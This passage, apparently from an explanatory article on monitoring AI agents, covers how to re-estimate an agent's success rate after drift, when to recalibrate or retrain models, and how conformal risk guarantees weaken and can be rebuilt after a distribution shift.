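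| Gradual fall from 0.80 to 0.60 over 2,000 tasks, measured at the end | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Periodic, with 0.80 on weekdays and 0.65 at weekends | about 0.76 all week | between 0.73 and 0.78 |

With equal weights, the estimate would need 2,000 tasks after the sudden fall just to get down to 0.70. Forgetting helps a lot with sudden and gradual changes, but it makes the estimate noisier, with a standard error that stays at about 0.028 however long the agent remains stable. Neither rule gives the right figure for the periodic change. Treating weekend tasks as a separate type would fix this, if someone notices the pattern.

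### How long to wait for new results

For a success rate near 0.65, 100 new results give an estimate with a 95% interval of ±0.09, and 350 give ±0.05. At 20 tasks a day, collecting 100 results takes five days and collecting 350 takes two and a half weeks. The longer wait is probably worthwhile if the estimate will become a detector's new baseline, because CUSUM is very sensitive to a wrong baseline.

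No simple formula gives the amount of data needed to retrain a prediction model. Retraining too early fits the model to noise, and waiting too long keeps an outdated model in use. *When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) proposes CALIPER, a test for determining from the new data alone when there is enough of it to retrain.

CALIPER is for data streams in which the next reading depends on the current state, such as machine sensor readings. It starts collecting data at the alarm and predicts each new reading from the earlier ones. It repeats each prediction several times, each time giving more weight to moments when the system was in a similar state. If similar states lead to similar next readings, the stronger weighting should reduce the error. CALIPER starts retraining when the accumulated error never rises as the weighting gets stronger, provided enough similar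 moments remain to support the prediction.

Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on recordings of human movement and car sensors, and on simulations of a chemical plant and of chaotic systems. They compared it with retraining after a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings. The best fixed size varied widely. For one type of neural network, 512 readings was the best of the three sizes for the chemical plant and the worst for human movement. CALIPER usually came close to the best fixed size without tuning for the particular data.

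CALIPER's results don't apply to a log of passes and failures. If the outcomes are independent, similar moments don't lead to similar next outcomes, so CALIPER has nothing to measure. A team might use it for a model that predicts a tool's response times, but for a success rate, the standard error already shows whether there are enough outcomes.

### Correcting the probabilities or retraining the model

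Updating the estimate to 0.65 corrects the team's records, but the agent still fails on 35% of its tasks. Similarly, recalibrating a model's stated probabilities makes them match outcomes again but doesn't improve the model's ability to tell good cases from bad. Improving that ability requires retraining or some other repair.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two responses on real records of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from before 2010 and then replayed the years 2010 to 2018 under four policies. Their drift-triggered policy measures each year how far the loan applications have moved from those of recent years:

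- If the shift is small, it does nothing.
- If the shift is moderate, it recalibrates, but only if the stated probabilities have become inaccurate.
- If the shift is severe, it retrains, and it also recalibrates if either measure of performance has become poor.

In the next table, AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a loan that defaults than to one that doesn't. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in the two measures combined. Rahman and Tabassum assigned a cost of 5 to each retraining and 1 to each recalibration.

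| Policy | AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The drift-triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice. Using the stated cost of each update, these add up to 7, so the reported total of 12 probably includes the initial training. The policy achieved about 60% of the AUC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the reported cost, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate than those from recalibrating every year.

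The policy's lower volatility is weak evidence in its favour, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they report the results, and the uncertainty intervals for volatility overlap heavily. Showing that the policy is steadier would require a test on later years or other data.

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average, but less steady from year to year. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to each year's loans and applied it to the next year's. They suggest that the curve partly followed short-term noise. An agent team with 100 new results has far less data. If it sorts them into five levels of stated confidence, each level has about 20 results and a standard error of about 0.11.

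A single correction for all levels is steadier. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), going from 0.80 to 0.65 means subtracting 0.77. The same subtraction turns a stated 0.90 into 0.81 and a stated 0.60 into 0.41. This works only if the change affected all levels similarly, which the team can check once it has more results.

### Guarantees that no longer hold

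Conformal risk control is one way to guarantee a limit on risk. It uses past runs with known outcomes to set a threshold on a risk score, so that the share of runs that are both accepted and faulty should stay below a target. The system stops the other runs, retries them or passes them to a person. The guarantee assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the past ones, and a changed tool can break that assumption.

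In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) apply the method to an agent's whole run, because a good-looking final answer can rest on a wrong document or a bad tool result. They score the risk of each step between 0 and 1 and combine the scores as if the steps failed independently. For example, steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.35. They also give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones, and are more cautious when few do.

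Opoku and Banahene simulated an agent whose document search and tools became less reliable partway through. The target risk was 0.08.

| Policy in the simulation | Risk after the change | Share of all runs stopped or passed on | Mean risk after the change, 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the final answer only | 0.104 | 56.8% | 0.110 |
| Score the whole run, fixed threshold | 0.013 | 64.3% | 0.024 |
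| ToolChain-CRC | 0.006 | 67.7% | 0.019 |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring the whole run. Adapting to drift lowered the risk by only half a percentage point in the 20 repeats. Both whole-run policies also kept the risk far below the target, so they probably stopped many runs that would have been fine. A system that stops two-thirds of all runs is safe mainly because it completes so few. These results come from synthetic data, so they don't show how often a real agent would need help.

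The formal guarantee after drift is much weaker than the simulated results. The method subtracts a safety margin from the target risk, and this margin grows as fewer old runs resemble the current ones. With 50 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the margin exceeds 0.08 until the method has the equivalent of about 540 similar runs. In another simulated test, the method's estimate of how far the risk might differ from its target had a median of 0.675 after the change, although the actual risk was 0.003. Opoku and Banahene say that when this estimate is large, the system should stop more runs, collect new calibration runs or report that the old evidence no longer supports the guarantee.

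Xie argues that after a detector signals a break, a team may need to suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them using results from the new conditions. Until then, Xie suggests falling back on another system, sending cases to people or switching off the affected feature. The article is a discussion without experiments, but its advice follows from the assumptions behind the guarantees.

Rebuilding the guarantee from new runs can take less data than adapting the old one. The basic conformal rule counts the faulty calibration runs that the threshold accepts, adds one, and divides by the total number of calibration runs plus one. The result must not exceed the target. With a target of 0.08 and 100 new runs, the threshold may accept at most seven faulty runs, so if 35 of the 100 are faulty, it has to stop at least 28. The team has to check the outcome of every calibration run, including those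 the threshold would have stopped. With fewer than 12 new runs, the rule cannot meet the target even if none of them is faulty.
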